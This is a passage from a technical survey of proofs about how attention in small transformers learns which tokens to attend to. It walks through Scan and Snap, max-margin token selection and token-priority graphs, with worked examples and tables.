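Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, found a very similar product in a model that classifies texts as positive or negative. They give each token $s$ a signed frequency,

$$\alpha_s = \frac{\text{occurrences in positive texts} - \text{occurrences in negative texts}}{\text{total number of tokens}},$$

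which equals the token's overall frequency times the difference between the probabilities of the two labels when it occurs. After one gradient step from small random embeddings, the embedding of $s$ has moved along the output vector by $\tfrac12 \eta_0 \alpha_s$, where $\eta_0$ is the step size, plus an error that shrinks as embeddings get longer. A word that occurs equally often in positive and negative texts gets nothing from this leading term, like "the" in the balanced example.

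Wu and colleagues also trained a two-layer attention model on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews until it converged. Words more typical of positive or negative reviews had correspondingly positive or negative output values, and they tended to have higher attention scores. We would expect this pattern from the gradient argument, but a pattern seen at the end of training can't show which step produced it.

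For next-token prediction on natural text, the best evidence comes from the model of Im and colleagues. Their recipe for the attention matrix $\bar Q$, described in the previous section, is the logit update under uniform attention, with the score $G_{nl}$ in place of the decoder entry $Y_{ln}$. Subtracting the average over all possible next tokens gives the contribution $g_l$ for a model whose predictions are still uniform. Subtracting the average over positions removes $\bar g$, and dividing by the number of positions gives the uniform attention weight.

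The same product of statistics also determines what an attended token adds to the scores through the value and output matrices, so attention moves towards the tokens that those matrices can already use. The attention weights of the model trained on children's stories closely match $\bar Q$, which supports the mechanism beyond invented examples, at least at the start of training.

### Attention stops moving when the error is gone

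The error signal is part of every contribution, so the pressure on attention fades as predictions improve. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* has a case where this can be written down exactly. Each sequence there contains tokens specific to its class and background tokens that contribute nothing. Let $\alpha$ be the total attention on the class-specific tokens, $\mu$ the strength of what the output and value weights have learned about them, and $p$ the probability of the correct next token. If the class-specific tokens contribute $\mu(1-p)$, the average contribution is $\alpha\mu(1-p)$, and the push on attention is proportional to

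$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\;\mu\;(1-p).$$

The push starts at zero, like $\mu$, and fades again as $p$ approaches 1. It is also weak when $\alpha$ is close to 0, because the useful tokens then have little influence on the output. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, it is weak because little attention is left to move.

In the same paper, Vashisht and Ramaswamy measured this incentive directly. They fixed $\alpha$, the attention on distinct tokens, at a chosen level, trained only the output and value weights, and calculated how much the loss would change if $\alpha$ rose by 0.005. With separate output and value matrices, training brought the loss close to zero even at $\alpha = 0.2$, and the incentive faded quickly once $\alpha$ was 0.4 or more. With a single merged matrix, the loss fell more slowly and the incentive lasted over a wider range of $\alpha$.

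The gradient favours predictive tokens only while more attention to them would noticeably improve the prediction, so a model that predicts well can still spread more than half of its attention over common tokens.

### When the next tokens are not equally likely

With unbalanced data, the row for "the" is no longer zero. If three quarters of the sequences continue with "are" and the shares are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its entry for "are" is 0.125 after one decoder step. The row now reflects the base rate, with "are" as the more frequent continuation.

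"The" contributes more than the average before "are" and gains attention, but before "is" it contributes −0.125 and loses much more attention than it gains before "are". Averaged over all sequences, its logit still falls, but only by about 0.005, compared with 0.016 in the balanced case. "Hinges" is a perfect clue, but its logit falls by about the same amount because "the" and "keys" already push the prediction towards "are". The logit of "key", the stronger clue to the rarer verb, rises the most, by about 0.006.

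The advantage of "the" doesn't last, because the errors for each verb begin to cancel over the whole training set as the predicted probabilities approach 75% and 25%. A word with the same share in every sequence then contributes nothing on average, even though its decoder entries are no longer zero. It falls below the average again as long as other words still help tell the sequences apart.

Im and colleagues show that a residual connection provides an average prediction of what follows the query token. Contextual tokens therefore don't have to supply the base rate, and attention can use them to refine the prediction. For the query "cabinet", the residual path could supply the 75% for "are", and attention could pick out "key" when the verb should be "is".

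## What has been proved about a one-layer transformer?

The calculations in the previous section cover a single step on invented examples. In *Scan and Snap*, Tian and colleagues proved that attention's preference for predictive tokens over common ones lasts throughout training in a one-layer model, and derived the order in which competing clues lose attention. The proof needs several strong conditions, though some of the conclusions hold without all of them.

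### The model and the data

The model consists of the attention logits $Z$ and the decoder table $Y$, which both start at zero. Write $c_n$ for the list of attention shares in a sequence with next token $n$, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The model rescales this list to unit length before the decoder uses it:

$$f_n = \frac{c_n}{\|c_n\|_2}, \qquad s = Y^\top f_n,$$

where $\|c_n\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.81, 0.49 and 0.32. Real transformers usually normalise too, but they normalise vectors built from embeddings, not the shares. The difference is small if the embeddings of different tokens are nearly orthogonal. In *JoMA*, Tian and colleagues checked that this holds in several trained models, including Pythia and LLaMA.

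The training data come from *sequence classes*. A sequence class has a next token $n$, a query token $\psi(n)$ and a probability $P(l \mid n)$ for every contextual token $l$. Each sequence in the class ends with $\psi(n)$ followed by $n$, and its contextual tokens are drawn independently from these probabilities. The cabinet example has two classes, one for "are" and one for "is", which share a query token.

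Each next token has only one query, though several next tokens can share the same query. If "are" follows "cabinet" in one sequence, it can't follow "keys" in another. Ordinary text constantly breaks this rule. The rule exists to give each next token a single list $f_n$, so the decoder has to distinguish only $K$ lists when there are $K$ possible next tokens.

### What each assumption is for

The model has no positional encoding, so it can't distinguish "The keys near the box in the cabinet" from "The box near the keys in the cabinet", although the first continues with "are" and the second with "is". Tian and colleagues defend this assumption by citing earlier work in which transformers without positional encoding still performed decently. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) reports that a one-layer, one-head transformer performed equally well or better without positional encoding. Both results measure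 performance, so they don't show whether attention develops in the same way with and without positional encoding.

Sequences are also very long. The fraction of positions that a token fills then matches its probability, and every sequence of a class looks the same to the model. For 1,000 contextual tokens, the bound in the appendix of *Scan and Snap* puts a token's actual fraction within 0.043 of its probability, with 95% confidence. That is fine for "the" but says little about a word with a probability of 0.01. (The typical deviation for such a word is much smaller than the bound, about 0.003.)

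The third assumption is that the decoder learns much faster than attention, $\eta_Y \gg \eta_Z$. This lets Tian and colleagues solve for $Y$ as if the lists $f_n$ were constant, then put the solution into the equation for $Z$. But attention eventually changes, and $Y$ still reflects the old shares when it does. They give no bound on the resulting error.

Later proofs often separate the two even further. Huang, Liang and Yang (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction*, train a feed-forward layer first and attention afterwards. *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) keeps the prediction matrix fixed while attention trains. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest the output–attention–output schedule described earlier as a milder simplification.

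Finally, the classes must overlap only weakly. The overlap of two classes is the dot product $f_n \cdot f_{n'}$, which is 0 if they share no tokens and 1 if their lists are identical. Let $E$ be the $K \times K$ matrix of these overlaps, with zeros on the diagonal, and let $M$ be the vocabulary size. The absolute value of every eigenvalue of $E$ must be at least $6/\sqrt{M}$ and less than $1/K$, and $M$ must be much larger than $K^2$. The upper limit keeps the classes separable, and the lower limit ensures that the overlaps outweigh certain error terms in the proof, which shrink as the vocabulary grows.

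With two classes, the overlap must be below 1/2. The earlier example, with shares of 0.5 for "the", 0.3 for "keys" and 0.2 for "hinges", has an overlap of 0.25/0.38, or about 0.66, so the theorems don't cover it. To meet the condition, "the" would have to fill less than about 42% of the positions, with "keys" and "hinges" still in a 3:2 ratio.

The condition becomes much harder to meet as the number of possible next tokens grows. Suppose every pair of classes has the same overlap, as when a word like "the" is equally frequent in all of them. The largest eigenvalue is then $K-1$ times the overlap, and the smallest in absolute value equals the overlap. With a vocabulary of 32,000, both limits can hold only if there are at most five possible next tokens, whereas a real language model chooses among tens of thousands.

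These conditions are sufficient for the proof, but the effect may also occur without them. The hand calculations gave the same signs at an overlap of 0.66.

### The signal that reaches attention

While attention stays fixed, the decoder receives the same list $f_n$ whenever class $n$ comes up. Tian and colleagues slightly modify its gradient so that training on one class leaves the scores for the others unchanged. The problem then splits into $K$ separate ones, which they can solve. Let $u$ be the gap between the score of the correct next token and that of every other token. Each time class $n$ comes up, the gap grows by

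$$\frac{\eta_Y\, M}{M-1+e^{u}}.$$

At first this is approximately $\eta_Y$, and it shrinks once the model predicts the token well. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a learning rate of 0.5, the correct token reaches a probability of one half after the class has appeared about 23 times.

Theorem 1 turns this solution into a formula for the signal that attention receives. Collect the contributions $g_l$ from the previous section, one for each contextual token, in a list $g$. If the classes are equally frequent and training has run for many more than $K^2$ steps, then in a sequence with next token $n$

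$$g = \gamma\Big(\iota_n f_n - \sum_{n' \neq n} \beta_{nn'} f_{n'}\Big).$$

The factor $\gamma$ is positive and sets the overall speed. It rises while the decoder learns and falls as the errors disappear, so attention later slows down. The coefficient $\beta_{nn'}$ is roughly the overlap of the two classes. A token therefore contributes more if it has a large share in the sequence's own class, and less if it has a large share in classes that overlap with that class.

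By itself, this doesn't explain why "the" loses attention, since "the" has a large share in its own class too. The explanation lies in the rescaling. If every token gained in proportion to its existing share, the list $f_n$ would stay the same after rescaling, so the first term has no effect on attention. Only the subtracted terms remain, and the logit of token $l$ for query $m$ changes at the rate

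$$\frac{dz_{ml}}{dt} = \eta_Z\,\gamma \sum_{n} f_{nl} \sum_{n'\neq n} \beta_{nn'}\Big[(f_n\cdot f_{n'})\,f_{nl} - f_{n'l}\Big],$$

where the first sum runs over the next tokens that have $m$ as their query. In the square brackets, $f_{n'l}$ is the penalty for also occurring with another next token. The other term is a gain in proportion to the token's own share, and it comes from the attention that penalised tokens give up.

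### Distinct tokens gain and a single common token loses

A distinct token never occurs with another next token, so its penalty is zero. Only the gain remains:

$$\frac{dz_{ml}}{dt} = \eta_Z\, f_{nl}^2\, \xi_n, \qquad \xi_n = \gamma \sum_{n'\neq n}\beta_{nn'}\, f_n\cdot f_{n'}.$$

Theorem 1 includes a proof that $\xi_n$ is always positive. The logit of every distinct token therefore rises, which is the first half of Theorem 2.

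The second half is about a common token, and it requires that the whole dataset contain only one. The overlap of two classes then comes entirely from that token, and its logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_{ml}}{dt} = -\eta_Z \sum_n (1-f_{nl}^2)\,\xi_n .$$

This is negative as long as at least one of the query's next tokens has a distinct token. Otherwise the common token may already have all the attention, with no other token for it to shift to.

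Tian and colleagues call the combined effect *discriminative bias*. Both parts of this effect depend on $\xi_n$, which is zero if the classes share no tokens. So distinct tokens gain attention only because there is a common token to take it from. Without a common token, the decoder could learn the task by itself under uniform attention.

### Several common tokens

Even the two-sentence cabinet example has two common tokens, "the" and "to", so the second half of Theorem 2 doesn't cover it. An extra result in the appendix allows any number of common tokens, provided that the data are symmetric:

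- All next tokens have the same query.
- Each common token is equally frequent in every class.
- The distinct tokens of any two classes can be paired so that both members of a pair are equally frequent in their own class.
- All attention logits start at zero.

Together with weak overlap, these conditions make the logit of every common token fall. "The" and "to" fit the symmetry conditions, since each fills the same number of positions in both sentences, and "keys" pairs with "key". (The two sentences still overlap too much.)

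The condition of equal frequency matters. For two classes, let $a$ and $b$ be a common token's rescaled shares in each, and let $\rho$ be the overlap. According to the rate formula above, the token's logit rises if

$$\rho\,(a^2+b^2) > 2ab .$$

If $a$ equals $b$, the logit could rise only if the overlap were greater than 1, so it must fall. But if a token occurs mostly with one of the next tokens, its logit can rise. In the following example, the overlap is 0.476, which is within the limit for two classes. The updates leave out a positive factor that is the same for all tokens.

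| Contextual token | Share before "are" | Share before "is" | Logit update |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.414 |
| keys | 0.35 | 0 | +0.188 |
| key | 0 | 0.35 | +0.188 |
| spare | 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.019 |
| front | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.019 |

"Spare" and "front" are common tokens by definition, but their logits rise, so common tokens don't always lose attention even under the paper's assumptions. They lose it when they don't help predict the next token, but a common token that does help can gain or lose attention. This agrees with the earlier finding that growth depends on how discriminative a token is as well as on how often it occurs.

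### The order in which distinct tokens drop out

Suppose two tokens are both distinct for the same next token, like "keys" and "hinges" for "are". Both logits rise, but at rates proportional to $f_{nl}^2$, so the more frequent token pulls ahead. Theorem 3 describes exactly how. It defines the *relative gain* of token $l$ over token $l'$ as

$$r(t) = \frac{f_{nl}^2(t)}{f_{nl'}^2(t)} - 1,$$

which is zero when the two have equal shares. It then grows as

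$$r(t) = r(0)\,e^{2\Delta z},$$

where $\Delta z$ is how much the logit of the leading token $l$ has risen since the start of training.

The derivation is short. The ratio of the two growth rates is the squared ratio of the two shares. Each share is proportional to the token's frequency times the exponential of its logit, so this gives an equation that contains only the two logits:

$$e^{-2\Delta z}\,\frac{dz}{dt} = \big(r(0)+1\big)\,e^{-2\Delta z'}\,\frac{dz'}{dt}.$$

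The primed symbols belong to the token that is behind. Integrating both sides over time and solving for $r(t)$ gives the theorem.

If "keys" has a probability of 0.3 and "hinges" 0.2, the initial relative gain is $(0.3/0.2)^2 - 1 = 1.25$. Add a third distinct token, "handles", with a probability of 0.1, and the initial relative gain of "keys" over "handles" is 8. As the logit of "keys" rises, the shares move apart:

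| Rise in the logit of "keys" | Share of "keys" ÷ share of "hinges" | Share of "keys" ÷ share of "handles" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 20.9 |

"Handles" falls to a tenth of the share of "keys" when the logit of "keys" has risen by about 1.26, while "hinges" falls that far only when the rise reaches about 2.19. In this scanning order, the distinct tokens that co-occur least with the query and the next token lose their share first.

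Dropping out here means losing share relative to the leader. The logits of "hinges" and "handles" keep rising, but however far the logit of "keys" rises, that of "hinges" can rise by at most $\tfrac12\ln(2.25/1.25)$, or about 0.29, and that of "handles" by at most about 0.06.

This is the *frequency bias* described earlier, but Theorem 3 proves it only among tokens that are distinct for the same next token. "The" can appear more often than "keys" and still lose attention to it.

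If two distinct tokens have exactly equal shares, their relative gain starts at zero and stays there. In practice, small random differences in the starting logits break the tie, and they can also reverse the order of two tokens with similar frequencies. Tian and colleagues suggest this is one reason several attention heads are useful. Each head starts from different logits, so different heads can learn to weight different predictive tokens.

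The theorem gives the order but not how far it goes. That depends on how much the leading logit rises in total, and thus on how quickly $\gamma$ and the overlaps shrink.

### Where the proof departs from ordinary training

The modified decoder gradient is the most technical departure. Under ordinary gradient descent, training on an "are" sequence also changes the scores in "is" sequences, because both contain "the". The modification cancels this side effect, but only by changing the decoder entries of "key" during an "are" sequence that doesn't contain "key", which ordinary gradient descent would never do.

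Tian and colleagues argue that the modification is small when the overlaps are small. They add that if all overlaps equal $\rho$, ordinary gradient descent follows the same path with the learning rate multiplied by $1-\rho$. But the last step of this second argument works only if every token in the vocabulary can be a next token, which means $K = M$. This contradicts the weak-overlap assumption, which requires $M$ to be much larger than $K^2$.

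A hand calculation shows that, with equally frequent classes, the first steps of ordinary gradient descent produce a signal of the same form as in Theorem 1, but with $\beta_{nn'} = 1/M$ for every pair of classes. Later, when the model has learned which $K$ tokens can come next but can't yet tell their contexts apart, $\beta_{nn'}$ is $1/K$. Both values are positive, so at these stages distinct tokens still gain attention and a single common token still loses it.

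The speed is very different, though. With an overlap of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the initial push on attention is more than 3,000 times weaker than in the theorem. The modification therefore affects conclusions about timing much more than conclusions about direction.

The scanning order holds without the modification, because it requires only that the logits of distinct tokens rise in proportion to $f_{nl}^2$. Ordinary gradient descent meets this condition while attention stays fixed. Once attention moves, the decoder entries reflect an average of past shares, and the exponential formula becomes an approximation. So Theorem 3 relies mainly on the decoder learning much faster than attention.

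It also relies on the rescaling to unit length, and so does the claim that *every* distinct token gains. Without rescaling, the logit of a rare distinct token can fall, as in the earlier "hinges" example.

Another departure is that $Y$ and $Z$ are free tables. In a real transformer, with $U$ as the matrix of embeddings,

$$Y = U W_V^\top U^\top, \qquad Z = \frac{U W_Q W_K^\top U^\top}{\sqrt d},$$

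and training changes the matrices on the right. As noted earlier, tokens with similar embeddings then share what the model learns. That could help a rare clue, but it could also pull a common token up along with a distinct one. The scanning order is the most exposed to this, since its derivation assumes that each logit responds only to its own gradient. The sign of the update for any particular token is also no longer certain. *Focus and Dilution* (2026), in contrast, studies a one-layer model with a learned embedding matrix.

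Starting from exactly zero also works only for free tables, because if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ were both zero, their gradients would be zero too and attention would never change.

Lastly, the query token can't attend to itself. If it could, it would count as a common token whenever its query has several possible next tokens, so any dataset that also contains "the" would have at least two common tokens. In a very long sequence, one extra position hardly matters unless its logit is high, but real models do seem to use the query's own position. In *Exclusive Self Attention*, Zhai (2026) found that the attention output at a position tends to be very similar to that position's own value vector. Removing this component improved language modelling in models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, and the gain grew with sequence length. Standard transformers include the query's own content, but leaving it out may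 therefore be harmless or even useful.

Because the model also lacks a residual connection, the mask keeps the decoder from ever receiving the query token itself. "Cabinet" determines which row of attention logits the model uses, but adds nothing directly to the score of "are" or "is". The decoder therefore has to separate each next token from all the others, including those that follow different queries, which is why distinct and common tokens are defined by counting over all sequences. With a residual connection, Tian and colleagues expect competition mainly between next tokens that share a query, and the local definitions mentioned earlier would then apply.

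### Similar proofs from the same year

Several groups proved in 2023 that attention concentrates on relevant tokens, with different models and data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers*, studied image classification with two labels. Each image consists of noisy copies of a few patterns, two of which decide the label by majority vote. Attention concentrates on the patches that match the winning pattern. They also proved that the number of training images the model needs to classify new ones without error grows roughly with the inverse square of the fraction of relevant patches. *Scan and Snap* has no comparable guarantee for new data. But the image model has to start from value, query and key matrices that already separate the patterns fairly well, whereas the tables in *Scan and Snap* start at zero.

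Oymak, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning*, trained only a prompt vector and a prediction head and kept the rest of the model fixed. They proved that the first few gradient steps are enough to find the relevant tokens. In their data, all relevant tokens share a component that marks them as relevant, whichever label they support, so training only has to find this marker. The tokens in *Scan and Snap* have no such marker, and a token's relevance depends only on the next tokens it occurs with.

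Tian and colleagues also discuss an analysis by Tarzanagh and colleagues that relates attention training to support vector machines, a classical method for separating two classes by the widest possible margin. That analysis fully describes the training dynamics when a linear boundary can separate the data. *Scan and Snap* allows more than two classes and doesn't explicitly assume such a boundary.

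*Scan and Snap* mainly adds a ranking among relevant tokens. According to Tian and colleagues, the other three analyses show attention going to all relevant tokens. Under Theorem 3, attention to "hinges" falls relative to attention to "keys", even though both predict "are" with certainty.

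## Does attention end up on a single token?

Theorem 3 shows that "keys" pulls ahead of "hinges", but not by how much. If the logit of "keys" rises without limit, "hinges" eventually loses its whole share of attention. Tian and colleagues conclude that attention starts changing so slowly that it stays spread over several tokens. This slowdown is the "snap" in their paper's title. In other proofs, attention logits grow without bound and attention ends up on one token, or on a small group of equally good ones.

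These answers differ more on how long attention takes to reach its final state than on what that state is. In Tian and colleagues' equations, the leading logit also rises without limit, but once the decoder has fitted the data, it rises too slowly to matter.

### How attention snaps

Tian and colleagues simplify their model further to estimate how far attention moves. They assume that all next tokens share one query, that the data contain a single common token, and that the factors that rescale the attention shares to unit length stay constant. Theorem 4 gives the solution under these assumptions.

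Let $K$ be the number of possible next tokens, $\rho$ the initial overlap between any two classes, and $u$ the gap between the score of the correct next token and that of every other token. After $t$ steps, the logit of the leading distinct token has risen by at most

$$B(t) \approx \tfrac14 \ln\Big(1 + 2K^2\rho^2\,\frac{\eta_Z}{\eta_Y}\,u(t)^2\Big).$$

(The published formula leaves out a constant, so it doesn't start at zero. This version does.)

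Time enters only through $u$. At first, the gap grows steadily by about $\eta_Y/K$ per step, because each step uses one sequence and each class comes up once every $K$ steps. As the predictions improve, the error signal fades and the gap grows only like $\ln t$. The slow phase begins after about

$$t_0 \approx \frac{2K\ln M}{\eta_Y}$$

steps, where $M$ is the vocabulary size. For 10 next tokens, 1,000 vocabulary entries and a decoder learning rate of 0.5, this is 2 × 10 × 6.91 / 0.5, or about 276 steps. That is a rough figure, since the formula omits a relative correction of order $\ln\ln M/\ln M$, which is 0.28 here.

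The table follows this case with an overlap of 0.1 and an attention learning rate of 0.05. "Keys" starts with 1.5 times the share of "hinges", as before. The last column gives the highest ratio the formula allows.

| Step | Score gap | Probability of the correct token | "Keys" ÷ "hinges", at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 28 | 1.4 | 0.4% | 1.6 |
| 138 | 6.3 | 36% | 2.2 |
| 276 | 8.6 | 84% | 2.4 |
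| 2,763 | 11.7 | 99.2% | 2.8 |
| 27,631 | 14.1 | 99.9% | 3.0 |

The ratio grows without limit, because Theorem 3 also gives a lower bound on the leading logit, and that bound goes to infinity. But training would have to run for more than $10^{75}$ steps for "keys" to reach ten times the share of "hinges", so in practice the mixture is fixed.

Tian and colleagues call the change a phase transition, though the table shows a gradual slowdown with no sharp break. They used $K = 10$ and $M = 1000$ in their simulation of these equations. Those values can't satisfy the weak-overlap condition, which would require eigenvalues of at least $6/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.19$ but below $1/10$, so the numbers illustrate the equations in a case the proof doesn't cover.

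### What the learning rates do

A higher decoder learning rate makes the final attention denser, because the decoder fits the data sooner and leaves attention less time to change. Raising the attention learning rate makes it sparser, since attention changes more before the error signal fades. In the example, lowering the attention rate from 0.05 to 0.005 reduces the highest possible ratio at step 276 from 2.4 to 1.7.

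Raising both rates by the same factor has a weaker effect. The transition happens sooner, but attention has moved just as far by then, because $B$ depends on the ratio of the rates and on the gap. Attention ends up sparser only because it spends more time in the slow phase.

Tian and colleagues tested these predictions on two artificial datasets and on Wikipedia text. Syn-Small, one of the artificial datasets, has two classes and 30 tokens. Ten tokens occur in both classes, and each class also has ten distinct tokens, which occur only in that class and have steadily increasing frequencies. They trained the model from the theory with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of sequences at each step. With both learning rates at 1, attention concentrated on the most frequent distinct tokens of each class. With the decoder rate at 10, training converged faster and attention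 stayed more spread out.

Both results agree with the theory, including the scanning order of Theorem 3. They also suggest that the theory's conditions are stricter than necessary. Syn-Small has ten common tokens where Theorem 4 allows only one, and with equal learning rates the decoder is not set to learn faster.

On Syn-Medium, which has more classes, Tian and colleagues varied the learning rates of the attention and the decoder. They measured the entropy of attention over the distinct tokens, which is zero if one token has all the attention and about 2.3 if ten tokens share it equally. Averaged over ten random seeds, entropy fell as the attention rate rose. With the attention rate fixed, entropy rose with the decoder rate only once the decoder rate exceeded about twice the attention rate. Tian and colleagues attribute this threshold to their assumption that the decoder learns faster. The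 threshold matters for ordinary training, where a single learning rate usually covers the whole model, although the effective speeds of its parts can still differ.

The WikiText experiments used transformers with one and three layers, ordinary embeddings and weight matrices, and a single learning rate of 5. In both models, attention in the first layer became sparse and then stopped visibly changing, even though the learning rate stayed the same. In the one-layer model, higher learning rates gave lower entropy on held-out text.

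The WikiText runs support Theorem 4 less strongly than the artificial data do. They show that attention freezes, but not how the freezing time compares with $t_0$ or whether the surviving tokens are the frequent distinct ones. Attention may also freeze for a different reason. In the theory, it freezes because the model predicts every next token almost perfectly. Real text allows several continuations of most contexts, so individual errors persist and attention can stop changing only when their effects average out.

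### Selecting one token by the widest margin

The best-known argument that attention ends up on a single token comes from *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023), which studies a model that sorts inputs into two classes. A prediction head, treated as already trained, assigns a number to each token, and the model outputs the attention-weighted average of these numbers. Training changes only the query vector $p$, which determines the attention logits.

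Each token has a score $\gamma_t = Y\, v\cdot x_t$, where $Y$ is the correct label (+1 or −1), $v$ is the fixed head and $x_t$ is the token's embedding. A high score means the token alone would push the output towards the right label. In the negative review "a dull film", "dull" might have a score of 2 and the other two words a score of 0. Shifting any attention from those two words to "dull" would then improve the output.

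Softmax can't give "dull" all the attention while the logits are finite, so the loss can always fall a little further if the logits grow. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that the query vector grows without bound and, under suitable conditions, settles into a fixed direction. That direction is the solution of

$$\min_p \|p\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad p\cdot(k_{\text{best}} - k_t) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every other token } t \text{ in every input},$$

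where $k_t$ is the key vector of token $t$. In words, it is the shortest query vector that puts the logit of the best token at least 1 above all the others. This is the problem a support vector machine solves, except that it separates tokens within each input where the classical method separates examples with different labels.

Multiplying this solution by a growing factor $R$ makes attention hard, meaning that it concentrates on a single token. With five tokens in the input, the best token gets at least 40% of the attention at $R = 1$, at least 97% at $R = 5$ and at least 99.98% at $R = 10$.

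Attention can end up on a single token that doesn't have the highest score. In general, gradient descent can settle on a *locally optimal* token, which only needs a higher score than the tokens whose logits are closest to its own. If the query vector starts out long enough and close to a direction that selects such a token, attention converges to that token alone. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that attention converges to the highest-scoring token from any starting point, but only for a single training input whose other tokens all have equal scores.

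The fixed head keeps the error signal from vanishing. Even with all the attention on "dull", the output is only 2 in the right direction, so the error under the logistic loss never drops below 0.12. Training slows because of the softmax, since little attention remains to be moved. A hand calculation with free logits shows that the share of the other tokens then shrinks roughly as $1/t$ under plain gradient descent, which is much faster than the logarithmic growth in Theorem 4.

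The argument works for any smooth, strictly decreasing loss, even a linear one, because the softmax saturates only if the logits grow.

In simulations, plain gradient descent slowed down and the length of the query vector levelled off. Normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so that steps don't shrink as the gradient does, reached one-token attention sooner. Tarzanagh and colleagues also trained an image transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, for 400 passes through the data. Attention from the classification token became sparser as the attention weights in the last layer grew. It moved in the predicted direction but concentrated on a few salient patches of each image instead of a single one.

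### When the decoder trains too

Tarzanagh and colleagues also analysed the case where the head and the query vector train together. They studied the *regularisation path*, which is the sequence of lowest-loss pairs found as limits on the length of each vector grow. Along this path, both vectors approach a maximum-margin direction if selecting one particular token per input separates the labels better than any mixture would. This condition rules out cases like Syn-Small, where several tokens carry the same information. The regularisation path also doesn't show how fast training converges, and gradient descent doesn't have to follow it.

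Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, proved convergence rates for normalised gradient descent. With a fixed decoder, the attention weight on the best token approaches 1 exponentially fast. When both parts train, the attention matrix approaches its final direction only at a rate of $1/\log t$, so halving the bound on the remaining error requires squaring the number of steps. Part of this slowdown comes from the shrinking step sizes that the proof requires. Their data model for joint training has a single informative token in each sequence, so attending only to that token is the right solution there.

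*Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (2023) extends the max-margin result to separate key and query matrices. Training them separately minimises a different measure of size, the nuclear norm of their product, which favours low-rank matrices. Huang and colleagues trained the feed-forward layer before attention and found that the weights of both also approach max-margin directions in next-token prediction.

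### A graph of token priorities

In next-token prediction, the same context can have several correct continuations, so there may be no single best token. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* by deriving an order of priority among tokens from the training data.

They build one directed graph for each query token. For every training sequence that ends with that query, they draw an arrow from the next token to each token in the context. An arrow from A to B means A was the correct next token when B was in the context. If a path of arrows leads from A to B but none leads back, A has higher priority. If paths lead both ways, the two have equal priority. Tokens that can all reach one another form a *strongly connected component*.

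Take the context "The keys opened the box. The", ignoring capitals and full stops. The query is "the". Suppose "keys" comes next in three quarters of the training examples and "box" in the rest. The graph has four tokens:

- From "keys", arrows go to "the", "opened" and "box".
- From "box", arrows go to "the", "opened" and "keys".
- No arrows leave "the" or "opened", because neither is ever the next token here.

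"Keys" and "box" can reach each other, so they form the highest-priority component. "The" and "opened" each form a separate, lower-priority component.

The attention matrix then splits into two parts. The *hard* part solves a margin problem like the one above. Tokens in the same component must have equal logits, and a token with higher priority must have a logit at least 1 higher than a token with lower priority. If the embeddings are orthogonal and have unit length, the smallest solution gives "keys" and "box" a logit of +½ and the other two tokens −½. Training multiplies the hard part by a factor $C$ that grows without bound.

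The *soft* part stays finite and divides attention within the component. In this model, the attention on a token equals its predicted probability, so the loss is lowest when "keys" gets 75% and "box" gets 25%. That requires a logit difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

| $C$ | "keys" | "box" | "opened" | "the" (three positions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 9% | 16% | 48% |
| 2 | 61% | 20% | 5% | 14% |
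| 5 | 74% | 25% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| no limit | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

"The" fills half of the positions but ends up with no attention. Attention still doesn't end up on a single token, because the data contain two possible continuations. If "keys" were the only continuation, no arrow would lead back from "box", and "keys" would get all the attention.

Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches this solution from any starting point if the loss is the negative logarithm of the attention on the next token. In their tests on 100 small random datasets, the correlation between the attention matrix and the predicted direction was about 0.987 after 4,000 steps of normalised gradient descent. With a squared loss and a more general head, training often settled on a locally optimal solution with one token per sequence.

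The assumptions are restrictive in a different way from those of Theorem 4. The next token must already be in the context, since the model can only copy. "Keys" therefore gets the attention because it is itself the next token. The graph doesn't cover cases where "keys" is a clue to a different next token, such as "are". The fixed head's output for each token must also respond to that token and ignore all others, which requires embeddings with at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. Real models don't meet this condition. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, has about 16 times as many tokens in its vocabulary as entries in each embedding.

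### Mixing two topics

*Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) uses the same graphs to study models trained on two topics. It defines a topic as a set of graphs, one per query token. Training on both topics merges their graphs.

Merging can turn a strict order into a tie but never reverse it. Suppose a second topic contains the context "opened the box. The", followed by "opened". This adds an arrow from "opened" to "box". An arrow already runs from "box" to "opened", so "opened" joins "keys" and "box" in the top component. Attention now spreads over all three tokens, which are tied in the merged data.

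Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez also proved that the model can leave the original topic only if some lower-priority token occurs more often in the context than every top-priority token. This result depends on their choice to give the attention matrix its limiting direction and length 1, at which attention is still soft. In the four-token example without the soft part, "keys" then has an unnormalised weight of $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, and the three occurrences of "the" together have $3e^{-0.5} = 1.82$, so "the" gets more attention. At $C = 5$, the weights are 12.2 and 0.25, and repetition hardly matters. Frequent tokens can therefore outweigh high-priority ones early in training, before the logits have grown, but not in the limit.

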